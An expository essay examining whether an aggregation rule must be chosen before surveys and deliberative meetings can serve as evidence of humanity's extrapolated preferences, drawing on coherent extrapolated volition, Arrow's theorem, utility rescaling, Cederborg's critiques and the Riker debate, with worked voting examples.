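# Whether an aggregation rule must be fixed before surveys and deliberations can count as evidence about humanity's extrapolated preferences

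## Extrapolated preferences, indirect evidence and aggregation rules

An extrapolated preference is what a person would want with more knowledge, more reflection and better self-understanding. Some proposals in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to) aim very powerful systems at these preferences instead of people's current wishes. The best known is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Under CEV, an advanced AI would act on humanity's extrapolated wishes where they agree. A group's collective extrapolated preference is the answer, or set of answers, that comes from combining its members' extrapolated preferences.

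Nobody can observe humanity's extrapolated preferences directly. In a later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky describes people who know everything the AI knows, can consider all the arguments as fast as the AI can, and know themselves perfectly. No survey respondent is in that position, so researchers can collect only indirect evidence of what an extrapolation would find, such as results from surveys and deliberative meetings.

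Organisers of deliberative meetings already make a modest version of this inference. One example is the Deliberative Poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in 1988. A random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, spends a weekend with balanced briefing materials, competing experts and moderated small groups, and then answers the same questions again. According to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, the changes in opinion "represent the conclusions the public would reach" with more information and engagement. At a 2011 poll in South Korea, support for continuing humanitarian aid to the North regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43 to 78 percent, and support for South Korean nuclear weapons fell from 53 to 34 percent. People either accept or do not accept each of these statements, so there is little to decide about how to combine their answers,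 but there is more to decide when they rank several options.

### The steps inside one claim

In a hypothetical case, a hundred people from many countries meet for a week to discuss humanity's long-term future. They hear experts, argue in small groups, and compare three options: settling other star systems (Settle), remaining on Earth for good (Stay), and putting off the decision for several centuries (Wait). The organisers report that informed participants "favour" Settle. Someone then cites the report as evidence of what humanity would want on reflection.

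Real meetings have so far kept to more immediate questions. According to EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, 40 participants in a 2025 Swiss citizens' assembly on AI produced 20 proposals on matters such as a federal AI office. The inference in the invented case takes more steps, which Aron Vallinder separates in *Preferences*, an undated outline for a philosophy thesis at Lund University. Vallinder asks how to determine an agent's present preferences, how to extrapolate them to full information, and how to aggregate the informed preferences if they conflict across a group. Anyone who cites the invented meeting as evidence of humanity's extrapolated preferences relies on an answer to each question.

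Even people's current preferences are hard to measure. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) cites a review of 41 studies of how people value future gains and losses against present ones. The annual discount rates in those studies ranged from −6 percent, which makes the future worth more than the present, to infinity, which makes it worth nothing. Baum attributes much of the spread to the measuring procedures. The results of a meeting about the next thousand years could depend on its procedure in the same way. Baum also treats whose views count as a separate question, which Vallinder's outline does not emphasize. In the invented case, the hundred people who represent humanity are all alive now, so nobody from a later century takes part.

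Extrapolation then has to estimate what people would prefer after full reflection from what they prefer after a week of discussion. Part of this is correcting factual errors. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, give the example of a person who opposes a tax law because they wrongly believe it will raise their taxes. Other parts are less straightforward. Vallinder asks what "full information" means, and in what sense the informed preferences are still the ones the person held before. Baum doubts that reflecting in a group reliably gives better results than reflecting alone, given groupthink, and holding a meeting already assumes that people should reflect in a group.

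That leaves the word "favour", and with it the step of combining.

### Preference profiles and the basic rules

A preference profile is the full list of everyone's individual preferences, before anyone combines them. An aggregation rule is a function from a profile to one collective ranking, choice or set of choices. Suppose the hundred participants end the week with these rankings, best option first:

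- 40 people: Settle, Wait, Stay
- 35 people: Stay, Wait, Settle
- 25 people: Wait, Stay, Settle

The common rules then give the following results. The definitions of plurality and runoff follow Northern Kentucky University's *Voting Methods*.

| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The option with the most first places wins. | Settle, with 40 |
| Runoff | If no option has a majority of first places, the leading options (here two) go to another vote. | Stay, by 60 to 40 over Settle |
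| Borda rule | Each person gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their last; the highest total wins. | Wait, with 125 (Stay 95, Settle 80) |
| Pairwise majority | An option wins if it beats every other option in one-to-one votes. | Wait, by 60 to 40 over Settle and 65 to 35 over Stay |
| Unanimity | One option ranks above another only if everybody prefers it. | No verdict on any pair |

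So the organisers told the truth, if by "favour" they meant that Settle was the most common first choice. But 60 of the hundred people put Settle last.

The order of the steps matters too. Vallinder's outline extrapolates each person's preferences and then combines them. Someone who cites the report starts from a combined result and guesses how reflection would change it, and that guess can be badly wrong. Suppose that with more thought six of the Settle supporters would move Wait to the top of their rankings, above Settle, and nothing else would change. First places would then be 35 for Stay, 34 for Settle and 31 for Wait, so Stay would win under plurality even though nobody had come to like it any better. A reader could not have predicted this from the original winner alone, but could have seen from the whole profile that it was possible.

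Even a complete profile of everyone's preferences still has to be combined into a decision. Konya and colleagues want to record what they call the will of humanity in a large matrix, with a row for each human being and a column for each statement about the future. (They calculate that if everyone alive contributed one statement and spent a year only responding to statements, at ten seconds each, they would fill 0.04 percent of it.) Getting from the matrix to a single decision, they write, requires an aggregation function, and they take no firm position on which one. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about AI systems that represent a range of human views: equal weighting, consensus, random choice and maximising the welfare of the worst-off express different normative priorities, and a description of the views does not determine which to use.

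### Arrow's theorem

It is natural to hope that one rule is simply the best. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, for rankings, no rule has all of a short list of properties that look harmless one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
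- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the collective ranking agrees.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the collective ranking must match whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

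With more than two options, no rule meets all five. Pairwise majority can violate social ordering. If three people rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which forms a cycle. The Borda rule always produces a ranking but violates independence. In the encyclopedia's example, three voters rank four options ABCD, BACD and BACD, and each voter gives four points to their first choice, down to one point for their last. B leads A by 11 to 10. If the first voter moves B from second place to last, B drops to 9 and A leads, although no voter has changed their ranking of A against B.

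Anyone who combines rankings therefore has to give something up, and the theorem doesn't determine what. Arrow called the conditions "value judgments". One can tolerate cycles, argue that some combinations of preferences will never occur, or drop independence. *Aggregating extended preferences* recommends dropping independence in a related problem, where philosophers try to compare different people's well-being by asking how anyone would rank being one person in one situation against being another person in another. The debate between the Borda rule and pairwise majority has continued since Borda and Condorcet began it in the eighteenth century, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* presents an election in which there are good arguments for two different winners.

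Arrow's theorem rules out a method that behaves well on every possible profile, but it does not show that a particular profile causes trouble. The hundred participants above produce no cycle, and pairwise majority ranks Wait first, then Stay, then Settle. Plurality and runoff still pick other winners. To show that a result depends on the rule, one has to apply several rules to the data rather than rely on the theorem.

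### Strengths of preference

Arrow's theorem also applies only to rankings, which don't show how much people care. An obvious way around it is to ask people for scores and add them up. In the 2011 LessWrong forum post *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, lukeprog suggested that CEV could escape the theorem this way, because the brain encodes preferences as quantities with a natural unit, the firing rate of neurons.

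Wei Dai replied under the post that the difficulty lies instead in utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome. In the standard theory a person's utility function has no fixed zero or unit, so many different sets of numbers describe the same preferences equally well. If the 40 Settle supporters in the invented meeting score Settle 10, Wait 1 and Stay 0, and everyone else gives 6, 5 and 4 to their first, second and third choices, Settle wins with 640 points to 365 for Wait and 335 for Stay. If each person's scores are then stretched so that their favourite gets 10 and their least favourite 0, Stay wins with 475 points to 465 for Wait and 400 for Settle, although in Wei Dai's sense nobody's preferences have changed. Another commenter, roystgnr, imagined a person who multiplies their own utility function by a hundred, which would leave all their decisions unchanged but give them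 far more weight in the total.

The economist Amartya Sen proved in general that numerical preference strengths do not avoid an impossibility result unless they are comparable between people. Comparability is a substantive assumption, and some people's values fit it badly. Baum describes two people with opposed "protected" values, which they refuse to trade for anything. Their preference strengths would be infinite in opposite directions.

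Even if the strengths of people's preferences are comparable, we still have to choose a rule for combining them. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) compares the utilitarian sum, which adds people's utilities, with the Nash product, which multiplies them. If one policy gives two people utilities of 9 and 1 and another gives them 4 and 4, the sum favours the unequal policy (10 against 8) and the product favours the equal one (16 against 9).

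### Three claims about the rule

Whether researchers must fix an aggregation rule before a survey or a deliberation can count as evidence is really several questions, and the answers may differ. It helps to separate three claims:

- The relativity claim: results bear on a collective preference only relative to some aggregation rule.
- The disclosure claim: whoever presents the results as evidence must therefore state the rule.
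- The timing claim: they must state it before they see the results.

The invented case makes the relativity claim plausible, except where everyone agrees, because aggregation is then irrelevant, as Baum notes. The disclosure claim is aimed at a common habit. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that work on value alignment tends to combine people's values, "often implicitly or indirectly". The organisers did much the same with "favour".

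The timing claim requires something like preregistration, which means recording hypotheses and analysis choices, with a date, before seeing the results. For the invented meeting, this would be a dated document naming the three options, the ballot format, the aggregation rule and the tie-breaking method.

The claim that the rule must be fixed in advance does not follow from the other two claims. Suppose the organisers choose plurality the day after the vote and write, "Under plurality, Settle won with 40 first places out of 100." They have tied the result to a rule and disclosed the rule, so they satisfy both the relativity claim and the disclosure claim. Their sentence is true, and it would be equally true if they had chosen plurality a year earlier. If they also publish the profile, any reader can work out that Wait wins under the Borda rule.

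Two arguments in the literature give reasons to choose an aggregation rule early, but neither shows that it must be fixed before data can count as evidence. Arrow's problem, as the encyclopedia explains, arises before anyone has gathered the preferences, because someone who does not yet know what people want needs a rule that can handle whatever they turn out to want. That does not invalidate a rule chosen later. Seth Baum insists that designers settle whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them "up front", and cannot leave this to the AI. His argument concerns machines that will act on the outcome, since a machine without a rule cannot begin to work out what society wants. Analysts can return to a data set later and apply a different rule.

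The timing claim needs a further premise about people. An organiser who hopes for Settle and has seen the ballots can choose plurality because it produces that result, then find respectable reasons for the choice. In its summary of later work on the same theme, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute warns that all three of Baum's choices are open to manipulation. If analysts do choose rules this way, and readers cannot detect it or correct for it from the published data, then the date on which analysts chose the rule is evidence about how much to trust the result. Both conditions are empirical claims that the logic of aggregation does not establish.

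## What the original proposal says about combining wishes

If CEV came with its own aggregation rule, researchers who offered a survey as evidence about CEV would apply that rule and then argue about how well the survey stands in for an extrapolation. In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky lists what should count when an AI combines people's wishes, and in which direction, but he gives no formula. Two pages later he withdraws most of the list from the core of the proposal.

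### Spread, muddle, distance and coherence

The paper starts with one person. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms Fred's decision is box A and his "volition" is box B. This case is easy because Fred would agree as soon as someone opened the boxes. Other questions need much more extrapolation, and Yudkowsky introduces three quantities to describe how reliable the result is:

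- Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. Someone might have a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that nobody can compute.
- Muddle is how far the wish contradicts itself. A person may not want the banana if they get it, and complain if they don't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now. At a short distance they would readily agree, at a medium distance they would need long education and argument first, and at a long distance they would find the wish incomprehensible.

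Yudkowsky calls these quantities ad hoc and expects to replace them, but they affect how much each person's wish counts. He defines coherence as strong agreement between many extrapolated wishes that have little muddle or spread, with no strong disagreement to counter it. Coherence rises as more people agree and as they hold their wishes with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. It falls as more people disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less.

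This kind of rule needs more information than the rankings from the invented meeting on humanity's long-term future. A questionnaire could also ask respondents to score the strength of their preferences, and could detect some muddle by asking the same question in two wordings. Spread is harder to measure, because it is a property of the extrapolation and no respondent can report it.

Yudkowsky also thinks it should be easier to counter coherence than to create it. The AI needs less consensus to prevent a specific outcome than to steer humanity into one, and distance, muddle and spread weaken a "yes" faster than a "no". Suppose our remote descendants would probably value cheesecake hugely, for reasons we cannot understand. Yudkowsky doubts that this is a reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but thinks it probably is a reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that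 exist. Plurality, the Borda rule and pairwise majority make no such distinction. To apply Yudkowsky's rule, someone would first have to decide whether the AI would bring Settle about or people would do it anyway unless the AI stopped them.

When the extrapolation is too chaotic, the AI suspends its work, asks a programmer or shuts down. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may not want anything in the relevant sense, but he would try a few definitions of "want" before giving up.

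### Sixty percent against ten

Yudkowsky writes that coherence is "not a simple question of a majority vote". In his example, a strong, unmuddled preference held by 10 percent of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference held by 60 percent.

Suppose that the other 30 percent are indifferent and that the AI adds up the weights on each side. If each member of the majority has weight *a* and each member of the minority has weight *b*, the minority prevails when 10*b* is greater than 60*a*, so each of its members has to count more than six times as much. Whether they do depends on how the AI turns strength and muddle into a weight. Say the majority's wish has strength 2 on a ten-point scale and the minority's has strength 9. Three simple formulas then give these totals:

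| Weight of each person's wish | The 60 percent | The 10 percent | Heavier side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 120 | 90 | Majority |
| Strength, halved if muddled | 60 | 90 | Minority |
| Strength squared | 240 | 810 | Minority |

All three formulas fit Yudkowsky's description of strength, and the second also discounts muddle, as he asks. He says the variables are quantitative but does not say how to measure or combine them.

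The asymmetry between "yes" and "no" adds another unknown. Suppose the AI acts on a wish only if the support weighs more than three times as much as the opposition. The majority gets its way only if each minority member counts less than twice as much as a majority member, and the minority gets its way only if each of its members counts more than eighteen times as much. Between those two thresholds, neither wish is coherent and the AI does nothing. This includes the first two rows of the table, where the ratios are 4.5 and 9. The factor of three is invented, and two or ten would fit the paper equally well.

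Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky changes his mind. He had been treating two questions as one, namely what process should start things off and what kind of world would be pleasant to live in afterward. He now thinks the rules about coherence and influence belong mainly to the second question. He calls them "auxiliary dynamics", meaning optional additions that humanity's extrapolated wishes might adopt. They could still be part of the starting process, but only if they did not make it too hard to change. He worries that a starting process built on compromise would be nearly impossible to replace, because replacing it would itself require compromise.

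The paper describes a starting process but doesn't clearly state how to combine people's wishes. In the questions and answers at the end, Yudkowsky often talks of voting. He tells one questioner that CEV turns inalienable rights into a majority vote, and he treats it as a real possibility that 80 percent of humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20 percent. He may be using "majority" as shorthand for the weighted balance he described earlier. But the two can give opposite answers when 60 percent of people are set against 10 percent, so a researcher following the paper would not know which to use.

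### Agreement, pizza and a parliament

In the later summary, Yudkowsky puts the test for agreement more simply: the AI should act to whatever extent most extrapolated people would predictably want the same things. For example, the AI would prevent people from being turned into paperclips, because nearly everyone would want that prevented, but it wouldn't interfere with pizza toppings, since people would probably still disagree about them.

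This works well for pizza because each person can eat their own, but the people at the invented meeting can't each have their own option. If the AI leaves the question of other star systems alone, the 40 people who favour Settle can build ships, and the 60 who ranked Settle last get the outcome they like least. Leaving a question alone favours whoever can act without the others' consent. The summary also leaves the threshold open, referring in different places to "most" people, "nearly all" and a "supermajority". The meeting would have a collective preference for Wait over Settle if the threshold were 60 percent, but none if it were 90 percent.

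Yudkowsky offers a small model of how to help people who disagree. Suppose two people ask for juice and you can bring only one kind. You bring a kind they both like, if there is one. Otherwise you find a kind that one of them likes and the other doesn't mind, and flip a coin or something similar to decide who wins. This is an aggregation rule, with unanimity first and a lottery second. It does not cover cases where a billion people ask for different things and feel strongly about them.

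For harder conflicts, the summary refers to a parliament, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom devised for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. In *Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom, 2009), each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and vote. A small delegation can concede most issues in exchange for getting its way on the one that matters most to its theory. Yudkowsky suggests the same procedure for conflicts between people. A vegan minority, for example, could use its limited influence to protect animals, and would probably succeed, because few others would care enough about harming animals to resist.

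Bostrom adds that the delegates should act as if a lottery will decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. If they expected the option with the most votes to win, a bloc with 51 percent of the delegates would have no reason to bargain. The parliament does in fact take the option with the most votes, but the delegates don't know this.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, prefer this version, but they describe the parliament as a family of possible methods. Choosing a parliament therefore narrows down the aggregation rule without fixing it. The methods differ in how the parliament votes, how it puts motions on the agenda, and whether it takes decisions one at a time or all together. Some can produce majority cycles if the parliament votes on each pair of options separately.

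### The same people under different rules

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Thomas Cederborg, 2025) examines several rules for combining people's wishes that someone might build into a very powerful AI. It assumes that the AI knows exactly what every person would want after extrapolation, so any remaining problems come from how those wishes are combined.

Cederborg's first case concerns rules that always choose a Condorcet winner when there is one. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) recommends one such method for AI alignment. In his example, 51 percent of people agree about everything and think it would be mildly nice if the AI hurt the other 49 percent as much as possible. That option beats every alternative by 51 to 49, so the AI carries it out, no matter how little the majority cares or how much the minority suffers. Cederborg points out that in ordinary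 politics a majority that barely cared would not risk a civil war over this, but with an all-powerful AI on its side it would run no risk.

Another rule can reverse the result. Suppose the options are: hurt the minority, leave everyone alone, or shut the AI down. The 51 rank them in that order, while the 49 rank leaving everyone alone first, shutting the AI down second and hurting the minority last. The Borda rule, with 2 points for a first choice, 1 for a second and 0 for a third, gives 149 points to leaving everyone alone, 102 to hurting the minority and 49 to shutting the AI down. Adding up strengths of preference would also protect the minority, since its members care enormously and the majority hardly at all.

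But sums have a different weakness, shown by Cederborg's second case. To stop people from gaining influence by reporting larger numbers, one can rescale utilities so that each person's have the same variance across the options. Newberry and Ord describe such methods as a way to give moral theories an equal say. Cederborg imagines a person named Bob who gives one option the maximum utility and every other option the minimum. Nearly all of Bob's utilities are the same, so their variance is very small and the rescaling stretches them enormously.

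With *n* options, the standard deviation of Bob's utilities (the square root of their variance) is √(*n* − 1)/*n* of the gap between his best and worst. Rescaling to a standard deviation of 1 makes that gap *n*/√(*n* − 1), or roughly √*n*. For someone who thinks half the options are good and half are bad, the rescaled gap is about 2, however many options there are. With 101 options Bob's gap is 10.1, so he outvotes five such people who all think his favourite is bad. To outvote eight billion of them, he needs about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options. Cederborg's example has more than that, because its options are possible designs for a successor AI, in which each person's delegate might have anything from zero to 10²⁰ votes. Varying the votes of just two delegates gives about 10⁴⁰ designs.

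A survey would not reveal this problem. With three options, Bob's distance is 2.12, while someone who spaces the options evenly has a distance of 2.45, so Bob has slightly less influence. A rule can look fair on a questionnaire's short list of options and still give one person all the influence on the list an AI would consider. People's satisfaction with the rule's results on a questionnaire is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave in an extrapolation.

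In the comments on *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), a forum post about Arrow's theorem, Yudkowsky asked what was supposed to go wrong if one simply added everyone's utilities, and then called the choice of scaling factor "the big issue". He also imagined an auction in which everyone has the same amount of money to spend on outcomes, so that nobody can dominate by caring more. He offered the auction as an aid to intuition, not as the rule for CEV.

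Cederborg's third case, which he first described in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), is about the parliament. A few fanatics sincerely want the AI to hurt everyone else as much as possible. Their delegates would vote for this, and since all the delegates act as if a lottery will decide the outcome, the others have to treat it as a real risk. To remove that risk, the others agree to vote for a punishment that is less severe but still terrible, and the fanatics can extract more in this way if their original wish is worse.

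In Yudkowsky's example, a small minority gains great bargaining power. One percent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If bargaining fails, a lottery gives each of the others a 99 percent chance of +1 and a 1 percent chance of −100, which averages −0.01. They would do better to accept an outcome worth zero and let the 1 percent use all the resources. If hell were 1,000 times as bad, the average would be −9.01, and they would accept an outcome much worse than zero. The 1 percent would never have won the actual count, and their power comes entirely from the fallback lottery, even though it does not take place.

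In a note added to the summary in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed with Cederborg. He called the problem more than sufficient reason not to start the bargaining from a random-dictator baseline, in which a randomly chosen person gets their way. He added that anyone who could not reliably see this, "potentially including Eliezer", was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. He named no other baseline. Cederborg notes that dropping the random dictator without a replacement would bring back the first case, because any solid majority could then ignore everyone else.

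Cederborg suggests filtering preferences before combining them. A preference about another person would count only if it expressed concern for that person's well-being or if that person approved of counting it. This removes the fanatics' threat, but a researcher would have to know which of a respondent's preferences are about other people and whether those people would approve of counting them. Most surveys do not collect this information.

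These populations are extreme, and nobody has shown that people would hold such wishes after extrapolation. If reflection removed the wish to hurt others, the first and third cases would disappear, but Bob's would remain because his favourite option could be harmless. Cederborg needs only possible populations to show that the rules differ, but showing that they would give different answers about actual humanity would require evidence about what people want.

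Cederborg goes further and argues that a group cannot be said to want anything until someone has chosen a way to settle disagreements, including disagreements about the method itself. He contrasts this with an individual, who exists before anyone extrapolates them and can object to a bad extrapolation. The cases do not prove his claim by themselves, since rules that give different results could still be better and worse ways of estimating one right answer.

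### Whether to combine first or extrapolate first

Stuart Armstrong (2014), in *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, proposes first working out a coherent volition for humanity as it is, and only then extrapolating it. This reverses the order described so far, which extrapolates each person and then combines the results. Armstrong compares a fundamentalist Christian, a total utilitarian, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian. In everyday life, their ideologies have little to do with whether they are rude or kind. The ideologies matter more in elections and charitable giving, and would matter most if each person could redesign the universe, because each one's paradise would be close to hell for the others. Extrapolation deals with these large questions, so Armstrong expects agreement to become harder as extrapolation goes further.

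A commenter under the post replied that reflection might make agreement easier, in which case it would be better to extrapolate first. The commenter argued that people who want different things can compromise on a joint goal instead of trying to conquer each other, and that history suggests cooperation has been growing. Another commenter answered that CEV is an algorithm and does not automatically continue historical trends. A third said that living together quickly makes people behave alike, but that their values converge much more slowly, if at all.

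Yudkowsky's 2004 paper gives some support to the optimists. Some disagreements rest on different guesses about facts, or on impulses that people would rather not have, and extrapolation should reduce these disagreements. Yudkowsky also extrapolates what people would want if they had "grown up farther together", which includes their influence on one another. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) objects that this way of thinking traces all moral disagreement to misunderstanding, too little thought or impulses that our best selves would reject. The objection describes the hope behind CEV fairly but overstates what the proposal assumes, since Yudkowsky allows that extrapolated people might still want nothing in common.

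The reply about cooperation is also weaker than it seems, because more cooperation might make people readier to compromise without settling which compromise they would reach. People who compromise still want different things, and the terms depend on what each side expects if the talks fail. This expectation is the bargaining baseline, which caused the problem in the parliament.

What a study can be evidence of depends on whether wishes are combined before or after they are extrapolated. Armstrong's version combines people's present wishes first, so the combined result of a survey or meeting is a rough approximation of that step, and a researcher can then ask how reflection would change it. Yudkowsky's version extrapolates people's wishes before combining them, so the researcher has to go back to the individual answers, as in the invented meeting, where second thoughts among six people changed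 the plurality winner. Both versions require choosing a rule for combining wishes.

### A rule that can rewrite itself

In Yudkowsky's proposal, CEV's initial process is also supposed to determine what process people would prefer, and then replace itself with that one. The replacement might combine wishes differently, or might not extrapolate wishes at all. One could object that committing to an aggregation rule is pointless if humanity might discard it in the first round.

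The objection confuses the starting rule with the final rule. Nobody can state the final rule in advance, because finding it is part of what the process is for. But Yudkowsky insists that one "cannot bootstrap from a vacuum", so the programmers need an initial process that is well defined in an engineering sense before they can ask what humanity wants. When people disagree about whether to change the starting rule, that same rule determines whether they have changed it, because no other rule is available.

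The starting rule can also affect where the process ends. Suppose 60 of the hundred participants at the invented meeting would replace the starting rule with pairwise majority and 40 would keep it. Pairwise majority takes over if the starting rule allows a simple majority to amend it, but the starting rule survives if amendments need two thirds, even though the participants and their wishes are the same. Yudkowsky concedes that different satisfactory starting definitions might converge on the same final one, or might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard. He would accept either outcome, as long as people end up somewhere good to live.

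He prefers to start with a process that combines everyone's wishes because it keeps more options open. Such a process could decide to give each person control of their own affairs, but one that began by giving everyone separate control could never decide anything for the whole. For the same reason, he refuses to write a list of inalienable rights into the process, and he expects that if he listed ten, he would get at least three wrong.

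*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that CEV requires a solution to the whole extrapolation problem. It proposes fixed minimum requirements of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, which it says almost any set of goals needs. These requirements would forbid a kindly deception even if an AI concluded that idealised humanity approved of it. Beyond them, the paper leaves room for a plurality of values, so people would still need a way to combine their wishes there.

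The possibility of revision limits what researchers can claim. They can work out what a stated starting rule would choose from a given set of individual preferences. They can also ask participants which rule they would want in its place. The answers are evidence about the first revision, but researchers need the starting rule to combine them. Researchers cannot present either result as what humanity would want after every round of revision unless they also have reason to think later rounds would not overturn it.

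Yudkowsky thought that even rough modelling of present-day people might correctly predict some aspects of CEV. He imagined an AI that is 99 percent confident that between 78 and 82 percent of extrapolated humanity would agree with some proposition, and suggested this might be enough to write the next version of the process. Researchers could estimate such a share without knowing the final rule. Whether 80 percent agreement is enough to act on depends on the starting rule, since it would meet a two-thirds threshold but not a 90 percent one.

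## Does the rule define the collective preference or only estimate it?

Cederborg claims that a group wants nothing until someone has chosen a way to settle its disagreements. This is one side of an older dispute about voting, the view that the aggregation rule is part of what "the collective preference" means. The other side holds that a right answer exists independently of the rule, which is only a way to estimate it.

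Suppose five people earn 10, 20, 30, 40 and 400 thousand dollars a year, and someone asks for their typical income. The median is 30 thousand and the mean is 100 thousand. Neither is wrong, and "typical income" has no exact value until someone picks one of them. But if two kitchen scales give different weights for the same parcel, at least one is wrong, because the parcel has only one weight.

If collective preferences are like typical incomes, "humanity would want Wait" is neither true nor false until someone adds a rule, such as "under the Borda rule", and a researcher who switches to plurality is testing a different hypothesis. If collective preferences are like the weight of a parcel, the claim is true or false without a rule, and switching rules changes only how well the researcher tests it. Anyone who publishes a survey as evidence therefore needs to state the rule if it defines the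 collective preference, because nobody can interpret the result without it. If the rule only estimates the preference, they need to explain how respondents' answers tend to go wrong.

Even if the Borda rule defines the collective preference, a survey can still be evidence about that preference, just as a sample of incomes is evidence about the median. The survey can be evidence about people's extrapolated preferences, and so about what the rule would choose from them. The defining and estimating readings differ only on whether the rule could still get the collective preference wrong if we knew everyone's extrapolated preferences.

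### Riker's argument

In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker gave the best-known argument that the rule defines the collective preference. In a passage that Kurrild-Klitgaard quotes in *Empirical social choice* (2014), Riker imagines an observer, Zeus, who knows every voter's true tastes but can't predict what the group will choose unless he also knows the method of combining them. Riker concluded that the outcome of a vote is sometimes "as much an artifact of morally imperfect methods" as of what people want, and that we usually don't know when.

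List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, distinguishes instability, which majority cycles cause, from ambiguity, where different rules choose different options from the same profile. The invented meeting showed ambiguity without a cycle. One of Riker's examples is a group of scientists who ranked possible spacecraft trajectories. Of four procedures applied to their rankings, two picked one set of trajectories and two picked another, and plurality would have picked a third. Riker called such results arbitrary. *Can Populism Be Defended?* explains that he meant they could not reflect the true structure of people's preferences, not that they were random or unpredictable.

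Zeus is in the same position as an AI that has finished extrapolating everyone's preferences. If people still disagree at that point, better surveys and longer deliberations won't remove Riker's difficulty, because Zeus already has all the information they could provide.

But the example alone doesn't show that "the will of the people" has no meaning apart from the method. Zeus can't predict the group's choice because that choice depends on the method. There might still be a fact about what the group should choose, in which case Zeus could know it and see which methods give a different answer. To rule this out, Riker also has to assume that the will of the people is nothing more than a method's result.

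### Two replies

Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn rejected that assumption in 1986. According to Mackie's *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory* (2009), they argued that one can treat a vote as imperfect evidence of the general will, meaning some independent standard of correctness. Similarly, a verdict doesn't make a defendant guilty, and a fair trial can convict an innocent person. A vote might also narrow the answer to a range of options without picking one. Some decisions may have no correct answer, in which case any convention that people agree on will do. Joshua Cohen, who defended a similar view the same year, could think of no theorist who held the purely procedural view that Riker attacked.

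Coleman and Ferejohn show that ambiguity alone doesn't make the will of the people meaningless, but they don't show that an independent standard exists. Mackie points out that Riker could also accept that there is a correct answer and still deny that voting finds it. If every rule gave a different result, even well-informed and public-spirited votes would not be good evidence of that answer.

Mackie's own reply is that the common rules diverge in contrived examples but tend to agree on real voters' preferences. He thinks they agree because they share the aims of equality, which gives each person's view the same weight, and centrality, which picks an outcome as close as practical to what the most individuals would choose. This reply added to his argument in *Democracy Defended* (2003) that cycles and manipulation are not harmful, frequent or irremediable enough to be a serious worry.

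These aims still leave room for disagreement, as one of Mackie's examples shows:

- 51 percent: A, B, C
- 35 percent: B, C, A
- 14 percent: C, B, A

Pairwise majority chooses A, which beats each of the other options 51 to 49. The Borda rule chooses B, with 135 points to 102 for A and 63 for C. Mackie regards both rules as natural extensions of majority rule to more than two options, each with its own flaws.

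On this view "the collective preference" is a little like "the centre of the city", in that people can disagree about which street corner is the exact centre but agree that it isn't in the suburbs. This answers Riker well when the options are close together, such as slightly different tax rates. It helps less with Settle, Stay and Wait, where even neighbouring options lead to very different futures. Mackie's evidence also comes from present-day voters and legislatures, and extrapolated preferences might be distributed differently. List reports that Riker's negative interpretation has lost support, but that it is still hard to deny that no single rule is best everywhere.

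### The jury theorem

Coleman and Ferejohn's reply treats voters as something like witnesses. Haret (2024), in *Voting*, contrasts choosing a bakery to supply a party with forecasting the price of electricity. If everyone wants the same bakery, it makes little sense to call the group wrong, but everyone could be wrong about the price of electricity. Pitis and Zhang (2020), in *Objective Social Choice*, call the first kind "collective compromise" and the second "collective estimation".

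Condorcet's jury theorem is the classic result about collective estimation. Suppose one of two options is correct, and each voter independently has the same chance, above one half, of picking it. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

If each of three people is right with probability 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648. With 101 people, that probability is about 0.98. But if each person is right with probability 0.4, the majority of 101 is right with probability of about 0.02.

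Much of this improvement depends on people judging independently. If all 101 people copy the same speaker, who is right with probability 0.6, the majority is also right with probability 0.6. If they all copy the speaker on half of the questions and judge independently on the rest, the majority is right with probability 0.79, and adding more people cannot raise this above 0.8. Participants in a deliberative meeting read the same briefing materials and hear the same experts, so a hundred of their votes may carry much less information than a hundred independent ones.

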